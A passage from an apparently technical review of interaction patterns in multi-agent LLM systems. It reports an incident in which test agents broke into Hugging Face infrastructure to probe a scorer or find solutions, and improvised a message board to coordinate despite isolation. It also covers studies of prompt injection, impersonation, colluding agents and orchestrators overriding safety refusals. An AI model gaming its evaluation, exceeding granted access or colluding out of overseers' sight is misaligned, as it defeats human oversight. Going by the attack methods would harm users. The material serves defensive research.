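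The two reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI writes that they were looking for the solutions. Both could be right, since most of the agents in METR's sample had both reasons. OpenAI's account of the training is the only detailed explanation of where the habit came from, but it is harder to assess because it comes from the company responsible and METR had no mandate to check it.

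The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, many tasks were impossible and some agents could run for days. OpenAI says that in early tests, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. Those tests didn't measure unauthorised messaging, so agents in ordinary use might still find each other. METR mentions incidents in which other companies' agents also improvised boards.

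Later commentary has mostly discussed what the incident means. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, called it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. A commenter on LessWrong, which hosts a copy of the report as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for tightly restricting the investigators' access and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. Commentary in *Understanding AI* expresses concern about groupthink, and about what agents trained to cooperate will do when they meet strangers' agents on the internet.

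### The designed topology and the actual one

On paper, OpenAI's test had the simplest topology possible, with no connections at all. A group of 1,200 agents has about 1.4 million possible one-way connections (1,200 × 1,199), and the message board opened up all of them. Each of the five choices that make up an interaction pattern looked different in practice:

| Choice | What OpenAI intended | What happened |
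|---|---|---|
| Which agents exist | Separate agents, each with one task | A group with coordinators, recruiters and teams |
| Who may message whom | Nobody | Anyone on the board could write to anyone else on it |
| Who acts next | No order, since nobody depended on anybody else | No overall order, but assignments, holds and vetoes |
| What each agent sees | Its own task and the results of its tools | Also the other agents' messages, files and programs |
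| What ends the run | The agent submits an answer or uses up its budget | The same, but some agents risked their own runs for the group |

The separate runs also became connected. An agent could pass on its research before its budget ran out, and some agents left behind programs that sent a message to the board after the agents had finished. A developer who studied the trace of one run would have seen the agent follow instructions from another run.

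This counts against a simple case for fixed patterns. OpenAI had decided who could talk to whom before the tests began, and no manager or handoff could change that, but nothing enforced the decision. In the systems described in earlier sections, whether they use a fixed sequence or a graph generated for each task, the diagram likewise shows only the connections that the developer or the generator specified. A message filter like the one Zhang and colleagues added to AutoGen would not have helped, because the agents weren't using a messaging system.

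The incident doesn't favour flexible patterns either. If OpenAI is right about the training, the agents improvised a channel partly because they had learned to cooperate through an official one. In that case, training models for flexible teamwork may also lead them to cooperate when the company wanted them to work alone.

A less dramatic version of the same gap could occur in an ordinary office. Suppose a fixed pattern sends every contract from a drafting agent to a reviewing agent, which is supposed to see only the contract. If both agents can open the same folder, the drafter might save a note there saying that the legal department has already approved clause 7. If the reviewer finds the note and skips the clause, the review is no longer independent, even though the diagram still shows it as independent.

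To find the actual topology, a developer has to list every place where one agent can write and another can read, including folders, databases, calendars and software caches. The list needs updating whenever somebody gives an agent a new tool.

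## How the pattern affects success and the spread of errors

In an ordinary multi-agent system, one agent can make a mistake and the next can build on it, much as the belief in a nonexistent check spread across OpenAI's message board.

Suppose a council has three agents plan a bus route. A counting agent estimates the number of passengers, a scheduling agent works out how many buses those passengers need, and a writing agent drafts the recommendation. If the counting agent mistakes a weekly figure for a daily one, the scheduling agent can calculate correctly and still request seven times as many buses as needed. If the writing agent receives only the number of buses, it can't find the mistake, however careful it is.

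Small error rates also add up. If each of five agents in a sequence makes a serious mistake in 5% of runs and nobody notices, about 23% of runs contain at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). A final reviewer that catches 80% of the faulty results reduces this to about 4.5%. As with voting, the benefit is probably smaller if the reviewer runs on the same model as the other agents.

### What stops a mistake and what helps it spread

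A check is more independent if the checker consults the original source. In the bus example, a reviewer could catch the wrong figure by using the passenger records, but not from the finished plan alone.

When agents share context, as in a group chat, they all read a wrong figure at once, so more of them can object to it, but more can also build on it. A central reviewer can compare several agents' work, but its mistakes affect the whole result. Agents that have to agree on an answer may give up a correct one because most of the others disagree with it.

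An agent sometimes accepts another agent's assurance instead of checking its work. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, give the example of a short program meant to report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. One agent pointed out a bug. The programming agent sent back the same faulty line with a comment saying it had corrected the bug, and the first agent replied, "Great! The code looks good now." Such comments could mislead all six systems in the study.

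### One faulty agent in a team

Huang and colleagues tested which team structures cope best when one agent is faulty. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or left the agent unchanged and corrupted its messages, by default a fifth of the lines in each one. The tasks were writing code, solving maths questions with hidden traps, translating, and judging which of two texts was better.

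The six systems had three kinds of structure. In the linear ones, messages went one way along a chain, and performance fell by an average of 23.7%. In the flat ones, agents wrote back and forth as equals, and performance fell by 10.5%. In the hierarchical ones, an agent at the top received work from agents that also talked to each other, and performance fell by 5.5%. The three structures ranked the same for both models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) and both methods. However, the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems, and doesn't explain why these differ from the 5.5% figure.

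These results may reflect the value of a second opinion more than the value of hierarchy. One hierarchical system had two debaters, only one of them faulty, and a judge, so the judge still saw an answer from a sound agent. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only one writing code. The researchers also tested one linear system and one flat system only on code, the task where performance fell most, but tested both hierarchical systems on all four tasks. Depending on how they weighted the averages, this may exaggerate the gap.

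Huang and colleagues then tried two repairs. The "Challenger" is an addition to every agent's instructions that lets it dispute what the others send. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads each message and corrects it before delivery. The table shows the effect on a linear team of an analyst, a coder and a tester, as the percentage of programming problems it solved:

| | No repair | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
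|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Corrupted messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The Challenger alone recovered more than 80% of the loss. With both repairs, a team with the most fragile structure came within about two and a half points of its normal score, and no model had to choose who acted next. For a developer with a working pipeline, adding a check is probably a better first step than redesigning the team.

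The Inspector creates a new weak point because it can rewrite every message. In a smaller test, faulty agents did more damage when they gave the instructions. MetaGPT, the software-company system, scored 26.8 on code with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager.

Obvious errors did less harm than subtle ones, and sometimes helped. In one case, an agent noticed a planted error and asked for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed an older bug that nobody had mentioned.

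### When the message gets lost

Huang's models are now very old, but a newer study points to the same explanation. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted the messages between agents in three fixed AutoGen workflows. Some messages never arrived, and others arrived late, out of date, incomplete or with altered content. The agents themselves all worked normally.

One workflow ran a planner, a worker, a verifier and a decision agent in sequence. Another added a direct connection from the worker to the decision agent. In the third, a supervisor gave the worker its task and judged the result. Under these faults, the workflow with the extra connection succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the one without it and 3.2% for the one with a supervisor.

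The gap is so large partly because of the experiment's design. The direct connection always carried an undamaged copy of the worker's evidence, and five of the six faults in the main experiment affected only the other copy. When the fault affected an earlier message, such as the request to the worker, the three workflows performed almost identically. The study therefore shows that a second copy helps if the fault can't reach it, but two agents that repeat the same wrong figure don't provide that protection.

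The supervisor did badly when it depended on one message, whereas a central agent in Huang's results did well when it could compare two answers.

Some runs recovered without a second copy. In a set of website administration tasks, the worker looked things up in a loop, so it could fetch information again after losing it. Of 110 runs in the sequence and supervisor workflows that lost an observation, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs that didn't receive another table all failed. This is good evidence for letting agents go back for more information, although these agents could do so within a fixed workflow.

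In many failures, the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble. This happened in 20.7% of failed runs with complete records and in 76.2% of failures involving incomplete messages. A missing message usually stops the work, but one that lacks half its evidence can still pass for a complete message. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer happened to be right, but the researchers counted the run as a failure because the supporting evidence was missing, a stricter standard than most benchmarks use.

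### Teams without planted errors

Planted faults show how a team copes with trouble, but not how often it gets into trouble by itself. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared ordinary teams across 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. They gave every structure the same tools and instructions and about the same number of tokens, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

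- In an independent team, the agents work alone and the program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents message each other.

| | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
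|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Error amplification in the traces | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Failure rate relative to one agent | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

The paper's introduction highlights the third row, reporting that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times while centralised ones limit this to 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They can't be ratios of wrong answers, because a single agent already fails 53% of the tasks and no team could fail even twice as often.

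The last row follows from the success rates in the first. Independent teams failed about 18% more often than one agent, and the other teams' failure rates were within 3% of the single agent's. Kim and colleagues give a range of 1.1 to 1.3 times for the increase in failed tasks, presumably because they averaged differently.

The 17.2 figure is also hard to interpret. Independent agents don't coordinate, and the paper reports a coordination failure rate of zero for them, yet they score by far the highest on a measure of coordination failures. When the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification had no significant effect on success (p = 0.658). A developer deciding how to contain errors should give this number little weight.

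The paper's counts of particular mistakes are more useful:

| Type of mistake | Baseline | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated calculation errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Forgetting something already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Misunderstandings between agents | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

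Teams whose agents checked each other's work, or had an orchestrator check it, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, while independent teams made slightly more. Orchestrators were especially good at noticing when an agent had forgotten something. But more communication didn't always help. Hybrid teams exchanged the most messages, but they had a misunderstanding rate of 12.4% and made more calculation errors (26.4%) than the baseline.

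Although checking removes many errors, the checked teams succeeded no more often than one agent, probably because both had the same token budget. Agents that spend tokens on messages and checks have fewer left for the task. A company that pays for extra tokens to cover the checks might see a larger benefit.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. On financial analysis, a centralised team raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then compared their findings. Checking also worked best on this task, cutting factual errors by 31.4%, probably because figures are easy to compare.

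By contrast, a single agent did better than a team at planning in the game Minecraft. It succeeded 56.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for a centralised team and 17.0% for an independent team. To craft a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. The centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting job was necessary. Each action also changes what the next agent has to work with, so an agent with outdated information makes mistakes that a single agent would avoid.

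The effects were smaller on most of the other tasks. Decentralised teams did 9.2% better than one agent on web research and 5.6% better on office work. All four kinds of team did slightly or moderately worse than one agent at fixing software bugs. On command-line tasks, a centralised team did 19.2% worse than one agent.

Kim and colleagues suggest that once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of a set of tasks, adding agents tends to make things worse. This rule of thumb held in 15 of 16 cases on two additional benchmarks, but its statistical basis is weaker than the paper implies. The result behind it failed the strictest tests, which supported only the finding that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easier for a team. Two of the benchmarks also used just 20 tasks for each combination. If the rule does hold, it matters more every year, because stronger models pass the threshold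 on more tasks.

The study used only topologies set in advance, so it doesn't compare fixed patterns with flexible ones. It shows that a team's structure can help on one task and do serious harm on another, so a developer who uses a single fixed pattern for everything will use the wrong one fairly often. The study didn't test whether a model would choose better during a run.

### TopoDIM's test with a faulty agent

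One experiment, in an appendix to *TopoDIM*, compares flexible designs with a fixed one when a randomly chosen agent is prompted to produce bad output. On a coding benchmark, a debate with a fixed topology lost 1.2 points. Three earlier designs that the paper calls dynamic lost 0.43 points on average, and TopoDIM, which draws a new graph for each query, lost 0.3. The paper concludes that dynamic topologies withstand malicious agents better.

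The test is much too small to support that conclusion. The benchmark has 360 problems, so 0.3 points is about one problem and 1.2 points is about four. A second run could easily change the score by a few problems. The researchers used one model and report no repeated runs or margins of error.

Even a larger gap would be hard to interpret. One of the three "dynamic" designs, GPTSwarm, finds a single graph and then reuses it, so its topology is as fixed as the debate's. TopoDIM may have lost little because it prunes its graphs, so that few agents receive the faulty agent's messages. A developer could get the same protection by drawing a sparse graph by hand. Losses were also small in every design, so the other agents could probably solve most of these problems without the faulty one.

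### False confidence, lost dissent and compromise

Two teams of agents can have the same success rate and fail in different ways. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this with forecasts, where an answer can be overconfident or vague as well as wrong. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in five coordination patterns on 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The events were already over, but they came after the model's training data ended, and the agents couldn't search the web.

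The basic measure is the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened, so it is zero when forecasts match those frequencies, as when events with a 70% forecast happen 70% of the time. Resolution is high when the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. An overconfident team can therefore get the same total score as a team whose forecasts are well calibrated but vague.

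In one case study, the agents in a pipeline produced false confidence. This is a natural risk when each agent reads only a finished statement, which can leave out the doubts behind it. In another, agents criticised each other's work, and the majority silenced a minority that was right. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also cite Wynn and colleagues (2025), who found the same problem in debates between models.

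When a team had to reach consensus, its forecast drifted to the midpoint. If one agent puts an event at 90% and another at 10%, they settle on 50%, and the event happens, the compromise has a squared error of 0.25. The agents' own errors would have been 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41, so consensus does protect against the worst agent. But someone who reads only "50%" learns almost nothing about the event, or about how sharply the agents disagreed. For a decision about safety, that disagreement may be the team's most useful output.

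Each of these cases comes from a single question, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. Across all 100 questions, three of the researchers' five predictions about the patterns came true, and no difference between two patterns was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The study's strength is its design, which responds to a criticism by Ao and colleagues (2026). They argue that most comparisons of multi-agent systems confuse better coordination with more information. If one team reads more documents than another, nobody can tell whether its structure helped. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore gave every pattern the same model, tools and prompt template. The paper is less clear about computing power. The summary says that it varied between patterns, but the introduction says that the researchers held the number of tokens per question constant.

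### Fourteen ways to fail

A different approach is to collect failed runs and sort them by what went wrong, as Cemri and colleagues did in 2025 for MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks and has 14 failure modes in three categories. The frameworks include AutoGen and MetaGPT, and the tasks were coding, maths and general assistance.

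| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task, disobeying the role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, missing a stopping condition |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early, no or incomplete verification, incorrect verification |

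Some of these failures depend heavily on the interaction pattern. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps are failures of agents that share one process, and don't arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own context. But separate contexts bring other problems, such as an agent never discovering what another one can do.

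The rules for ending a run also affect success. A group chat can stop too early because a model reports success, as in the eclipse lesson. A fixed sequence can't skip its last step, but it may still produce poor work. In a one-way sequence, an agent that doesn't understand its input also can't ask earlier agents for clarification, so it has to guess.

A fixed pattern can ensure that some verification happens, as OptiGuide's does, but it can't ensure that the reviewer is correct. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to label runs of investigative agents, and incorrect verification was the failure mode that best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Repeated steps were common in both (71% and 59%), so repetition is often part of the search.

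That result is slightly circular, since any wrong answer an investigation gives must have got past whatever check it had. Still, it suggests that developers should put at least as much effort into the quality of a check as into where it comes in the order.

MAST's percentages need more caution than its categories. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite it for the claim that specification and coordination problems cause 79% of failures, but *Maat* (2026) leaves out the frequencies of individual failure modes because they changed between versions of the taxonomy. Another reason for caution is that a language model labelled the traces. Humans and models agree well on such labels in some tests, but *MAESTRO* (2026) tried three additional models as judges and found that they could disagree about why the same run had failed.

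Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also write that multi-agent systems fail "in production" at rates of 41% to 87%, again citing Cemri and colleagues. But by their own description, those traces come from frameworks working on coding, maths and general tasks. They are weak evidence of failure rates in companies, which may choose easier jobs or check the results more carefully.

### Do fixed or flexible patterns contain errors better?

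None of these studies compares how far a mistake spreads in fixed and flexible teams with the same agents, information and checks. Without that comparison, a general claim that either kind of team limits the spread of errors better is mostly speculation. There is better evidence about what a pattern should include, which depends on the task.

A fixed pattern with a compulsory review is the best choice for work with known steps and easily checked results, such as compiling accounts or writing a standard piece of code. The code that runs the agents can guarantee that the review happens, and Huang's repairs suggest that a review lets even a simple chain of agents cope with a bad one. The reviewer should see the original data and, if the budget allows, a second answer from an agent that hasn't read the first.

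The case for flexibility is stronger when agents do research on the web or in unfamiliar records. Nobody can predict which facts will be missing or doubtful, so the decision to look again has to be made during the run. A second look can be valuable, as the website administration tasks show. If the designer knows where the gaps will appear, a loop in a fixed workflow is enough. Otherwise, a model has to choose the next step, with the risk that it will decide not to look again.

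When each step changes the situation for the next, as in the Minecraft tasks, a single agent is usually better than either kind of team. A separate reviewer could still check the finished result.

For forecasts and other matters of judgment, agents should write down their answers before reading anyone else's, and the final report should show the range of answers. A fixed first round can enforce this independence, even if the discussion afterwards follows no fixed pattern.

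## How the pattern affects exposure to hostile input

An attacker can choose words that push a system towards a particular harmful action, such as leaking a file, whereas accidental errors and random planted faults, like the one in TopoDIM's test, aren't directed at any particular outcome.

The usual method of attack is prompt injection, in which someone places text in a system's input or sources so that a model treats it as an instruction. In a direct injection, the text is part of the user's request. In an indirect injection, it is in something the system reads while working, such as a web page or an email, so the user may be a victim of the attack. Both can work because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

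### Corrupting the content and changing the route

Suppose a housing association uses agents to answer tenants' emails about repairs. One agent reads each email, a second books a contractor and a third drafts the reply. A fourth can issue refunds, but the association needs it only for complaints. Then an email about a broken boiler arrives with a hostile instruction in it.

If the first three agents work in a fixed sequence, the hostile text can corrupt what they write. The reader might describe a minor repair as an emergency, and the second agent might then book an expensive contractor. But the text can't activate the refund agent, which isn't in the sequence, and it can't remove or reorder steps.

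If a manager model picks the next agent, it bases its choice on what it has read, including the email or a summary of it. Hostile text in the email can therefore influence which agents run as well as the answer. The manager might call the refund agent, skip a reviewer or end the run early, unless program code prevents it. With handoffs, the agent that reads the email may also choose which agent acts next.

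A fixed route protects the association much less if the dangerous agent is already on it. If every email went through the refund agent, an attacker wouldn't need to change the order of the agents to reach it. Branches that depend on a model's verdict also weaken the protection, because hostile text can change the verdict. Even then, the run can only take another path that the developer drew.

### Six kinds of attack

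Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, tested how well different patterns withstand attacks. They built a team of four agents for each of five domains: education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Their benchmark has 100 harmless tasks and 300 adversarial cases, with 50 cases for each of six kinds of attack:

- direct prompt injection;
- indirect prompt injection, through the output of a tool;
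- impersonation, where the request falsely claims to come from someone in authority;
- a "Byzantine" agent, which returns false or useless results;
- colluding agents, which work together towards a harmful goal;
- contradicting agents, which have similar jobs and give conflicting answers to derail the work.

The researchers counted an injection as successful if an agent called the harmful tool, which was simulated. A program can check this from the logs. Attacks by compromised agents were harder to score, so GPT-4o judged them, but it matched human labels less well on these attacks, with an F-1 score of 75% for contradicting agents.

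Ten models ran in three AutoGen patterns: a central orchestrator (Magentic-One), a fixed rotation (round-robin) and handoffs (Swarm). Seven of the models also ran in CrewAI, another framework, which has a central orchestrator and a fixed sequence but no equivalent of Swarm.

The paper gives the results for each model separately. Averaged over the ten models, the AutoGen results are:

| | Central orchestrator | Fixed rotation | Handoffs |
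|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection succeeded | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Impersonation succeeded | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Indirect injection succeeded | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| Byzantine agent succeeded | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Colluding agents succeeded | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Contradicting agents succeeded | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Robustness score (higher is better) | 36.4 | 30.5 | 33.6 |

### Where the pattern mattered

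The pattern made the biggest difference to indirect injection, which succeeded about twice as often in the fixed rotation as with the orchestrator. The housing example might suggest the opposite. A likely reason for the difference is that every agent in the rotation gets a turn and reads the same thread, so the agent with the harmful tool will eventually see the hostile text even if the text doesn't change the route. In Magentic-One, that agent acts only when the Orchestrator sends it work, and the Orchestrator follows a plan it wrote before any agent read the text. Kavathekar and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

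The rotation is also close to the worst case for a fixed pattern. A sequence might do much better if each agent saw only what it needed and the agents that read outside text had no dangerous tools.

The paper gives confidence intervals for single models, and they are wide. Indirect injection succeeded against GPT-4 in 36% of cases with both the orchestrator and the rotation, with 95% intervals of about 19% to 53% for the orchestrator and 19% to 55% for the rotation. The table of intervals for handoffs appears to duplicate the orchestrator's, so it can't be used.

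Treating the ten models as a sample gives rough 95% intervals for the differences between patterns. On indirect injection, the gap with the orchestrator is 29 points for the rotation (16 to 42) and 24 points for handoffs (15 to 34). The rotation and handoffs differ by only 5 points, and the interval for that difference includes zero. These intervals account for differences between models but not for the choice of cases, since every model faced the same 50.

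The gap is less clear in CrewAI. Indirect injection succeeded in about 35% of cases with the central orchestrator and 43% with the fixed sequence, and the interval for that difference includes zero.

### Where the attack or the model mattered more

The kind of attack mattered more than the pattern. Impersonation succeeded about 80% of the time in every AutoGen pattern, and colluding agents rarely reached their full goal in any of them. Direct injection and impersonation both arrive in the user's request, which agents in every pattern treat as their task. This is probably why changing the order of agents helps little.

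The ranking of attacks varies between systems, though. In a test of one six-agent system, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that direct injection succeeded only 19% of the time, compared with 43% for injection through tool outputs and 31% for injection through messages between agents.

The model also mattered, sometimes more than the pattern. In the rotation, indirect injection succeeded 38% of the time with closed models such as GPT-4o and 75% with open ones such as Qwen3-32B. For direct injection, the best pattern depended on the model. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the attack succeeded 94% of the time under the orchestrator and 30% with handoffs. With GPT-4o, the figures were 78% and 88%. A developer who chose a pattern based on the averages could easily pick the wrong one for their model.

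### What the robustness score measures

Kavathekar and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in an "Effective Robustness Score":

ERS = 2SP/(S + P)

P is the percentage of the required tools that the system calls correctly on harmless tasks. S is a safety score, and for each attack it starts from

A1 + 0.5 × A2 − 0.5 × A3 − A4

where A1 is the percentage of immediate refusals, A2 is late refusals, A3 is attacks that failed without a refusal, and A4 is successful attacks. The formula heavily favours refusals. If every attack failed but no agent ever refused, the system would score −50 on a scale from −100 to 100.

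The paper then rescales the result to 0–100, but doesn't make clear how. If the rescaling used the full range, GPT-4 with the orchestrator would get a safety score of about 16, but the paper reports 35. The attack success rates are therefore a better guide than the composite score.

The composite score doesn't separate the patterns clearly. In AutoGen, the orchestrator leads the rotation by about 6 points, with a rough interval from −1 to 12, and leads handoffs by less. In CrewAI, the fixed sequence averages 45.0 and the orchestrator 43.7, but without one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed sequence averages 39.0 and the orchestrator 40.0.

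The framework also mattered for Llama. Direct injection succeeded against it 88% of the time in AutoGen's fixed rotation but 2% of the time in CrewAI's fixed sequence, where it refused almost everything. The researchers credit CrewAI's better safety scores to assigning tasks to agents at the start instead of during the run. That would favour fixed patterns, but they didn't isolate the effect of this feature, and Llama accounts for much of the difference in scores.

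### The same model in different patterns

Two studies compared designs using GPT-4o throughout. One of them, *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025), tested a single agent and five multi-agent systems on four benchmarks. On the benchmark that adds hostile instructions to a harmless request, the single agent carried out 81.5% of the attacks. The three systems with a central orchestrator carried out between 71% and 93%, and the two decentralised systems carried out 84% and 99%. The centralised systems differed by up to 22 points, more than the 12-point gap between the averages of the two groups.

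In the other benchmarks, the attacker is the user, who makes harmful requests. The ranking changed from one benchmark to the next. Magentic-One completed 84% of the harmful coding tasks, compared with 62.5% for the single agent, but only 29% of a set of harmful requests for tool use, about half the single agent's rate.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, also studied harmful requests from users, across 13 configurations. In one set of tests, the topology stayed the same, with an orchestrator at the centre, and only the division of work changed. The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the harmful task:

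| | Harmful browser tasks | Harmful coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, one action at a time | 3.0% | 25.0% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% |

Both papers attribute the problem to the way orchestrators split up tasks. An agent that receives only "click this button" can't tell that the click is part of a fraud. Magentic-One works this way. Its small instructions may make its logs easier to follow, but they also hide the purpose of the work from the agent carrying it out. The browser results complicate this explanation, because the executor that received one action at a time completed the fewest harmful tasks. In that set-up, the orchestrator refused 82% of requests at the planning stage, compared with 40% when it had two specialists, so the difference began before any agent received an instruction.

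In a later comparison, *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the choice of model had the largest effect of any single factor measured, but the effect of the interaction pattern was not much smaller. Single agents without defences carried out between 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 27% (Llama 70B) of harmful browser tasks. Putting Qwen3-235B under an orchestrator raised its rate from 17% to 36%, an increase of 19 points (95% interval 7 to 31).

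### Routing around a compromised agent

One argument for flexible patterns is that they can let a system avoid an agent that an attacker controls. If the agent's messages become strange, an orchestrator can stop calling it and give its work to another agent, whereas a fixed rotation will still give it a turn in every round.

The figures in TAMAS partly support this. With two colluding agents in the team, at least one of them used its harmful tool in 34% of cases in the rotation, compared with 22% with either the orchestrator or handoffs. Contradicting agents also succeeded most often in the rotation. But a single Byzantine agent, which should be the easiest to avoid, succeeded almost equally often in all three patterns. The paper doesn't report whether the orchestrator ever recognised a compromised agent and avoided it. It may have called those agents less often because the task didn't need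 them.

Rerouting also works only if the component that chooses the route can be trusted. With handoffs, a compromised agent can choose its own successor, so it could pass the work to whichever agent is easiest to mislead.

More seriously, a system that can bypass a bad agent can also bypass a cautious one. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reports several cases in which a system completed a harmful action after one of its agents had refused for safety reasons. In one, a different agent wrote what the first had refused to write.

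Arora and colleagues measured how often this happens with harmful coding requests. In 4.7% of Magentic-One runs, the work continued after an agent below the orchestrator refused or gave a warning. The researchers call this infrequent, but such an agent's refusal stopped the work in only 9.0% of runs, so the system overrode about a third of these objections. LangGraph, another framework, overrode about a tenth. In one LangGraph run, an agent refused, and the orchestrator then gave the full task to a second agent, which completed it.

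An orchestrator that responds to every failure by trying another agent will do the same after a refusal. It may be unable to tell a sound agent's refusal from a compromised agent's obstruction, since both stop the task. A developer could write a rule in code that ends the run, or calls a person, whenever an agent refuses on safety grounds. Some runs would stop unnecessarily, and an attacker might provoke refusals to block the work, but that is usually better than completing a harmful action.

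The evidence is stronger for checking what a compromised agent does than for routing around it. In their *ORBIT* tests, Hagag and colleagues planted one compromised agent in a coding team with an orchestrator, and it succeeded in 72% of cases (95% interval 58% to 83%). When a second model checked each action before it happened, success fell to 12% (6% to 24%). The check wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, though the agents usually recovered by trying again. Two colluding agents succeeded 30% of the time with or without the check, because each of their actions could look harmless by itself. The attacks followed fixed templates, so a determined attacker might get past the check more often.

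### Weak readers in newer systems

The models in TAMAS are old, and newer ones resist explicit hostile instructions much better. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested two current coding products, Claude Code and Codex, on 180 questions about invented facts, with the answers stored in files. Explicit instructions planted for the model reading the files failed everywhere the researchers tried them. Forged records that simply stated a false fact were more successful, especially when a cheaper model read the files.

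In one test, Claude Opus 5 accepted a false fact once in 180 questions when it searched the files itself. It accepted the fact 75 times when it relied on a report from Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, and never when a second copy of Opus 5 was the reader. Codex, tested with a different forgery, accepted it 0 times alone, 44 times with a weaker reader and once with a reader of equal strength. The harm in these tests therefore came mainly from having a weaker model read the outside text, while the handover itself did little harm.

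The reports explain part of this. The forgeries contained signs that they were false, and Opus 5 noticed a missing source reference in all 180 cases when it opened the file itself. Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96 cases, and the orchestrator still accepted the false fact in 21 of those.

The results depend on the type of forgery. Codex accepted another type 172 times out of 180 even without delegating, so a strong reader does not guarantee detection. The researchers also forced the orchestrators to delegate, whereas in ordinary use they could open a suspicious file themselves. The attack failed in a code repository, where checking a claim takes a single search.

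Both products let a model direct the work, but a fixed sequence in which a cheap model summarises documents for an expensive one would probably have the same weakness. It is easier to fix there because the developer knows in advance which agents will read outside text and can use the strongest model for them. When a model assigns the reading during the run, any agent with access to files or the web may read outside text, so the developer has to use a strong enough model for all of them or restrict which ones can read it.

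## Putting limits on flexible patterns

A developer who can't plan every step of a run in advance can still rule out the worst sequences of steps. In a constrained pattern, a model makes choices during the run, and program code blocks some of them. The code can restrict which agent acts next, which tools an agent may use, how long the run lasts, or which actions need a person's approval.

Putting the same restrictions in a prompt is easier but less reliable, as AutoGen's chess games showed. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that, on the FlowBench benchmark, even strong models struggle to follow a workflow they are given.

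### Lists of allowed speakers

In AG2's group chat, the developer can list which agents may speak after each agent, or which may not. The manager then chooses only from the agents allowed. In AG2's example, five agents have to turn the number 3 into 10. One adds 1, one subtracts 1, one doubles, one halves, and one repeats the current number. Without limits, three calculations would be enough (add, add, double). But the adding agent isn't allowed to speak twice in a row, so the repeating agent has to speak between the two additions, which adds one turn.

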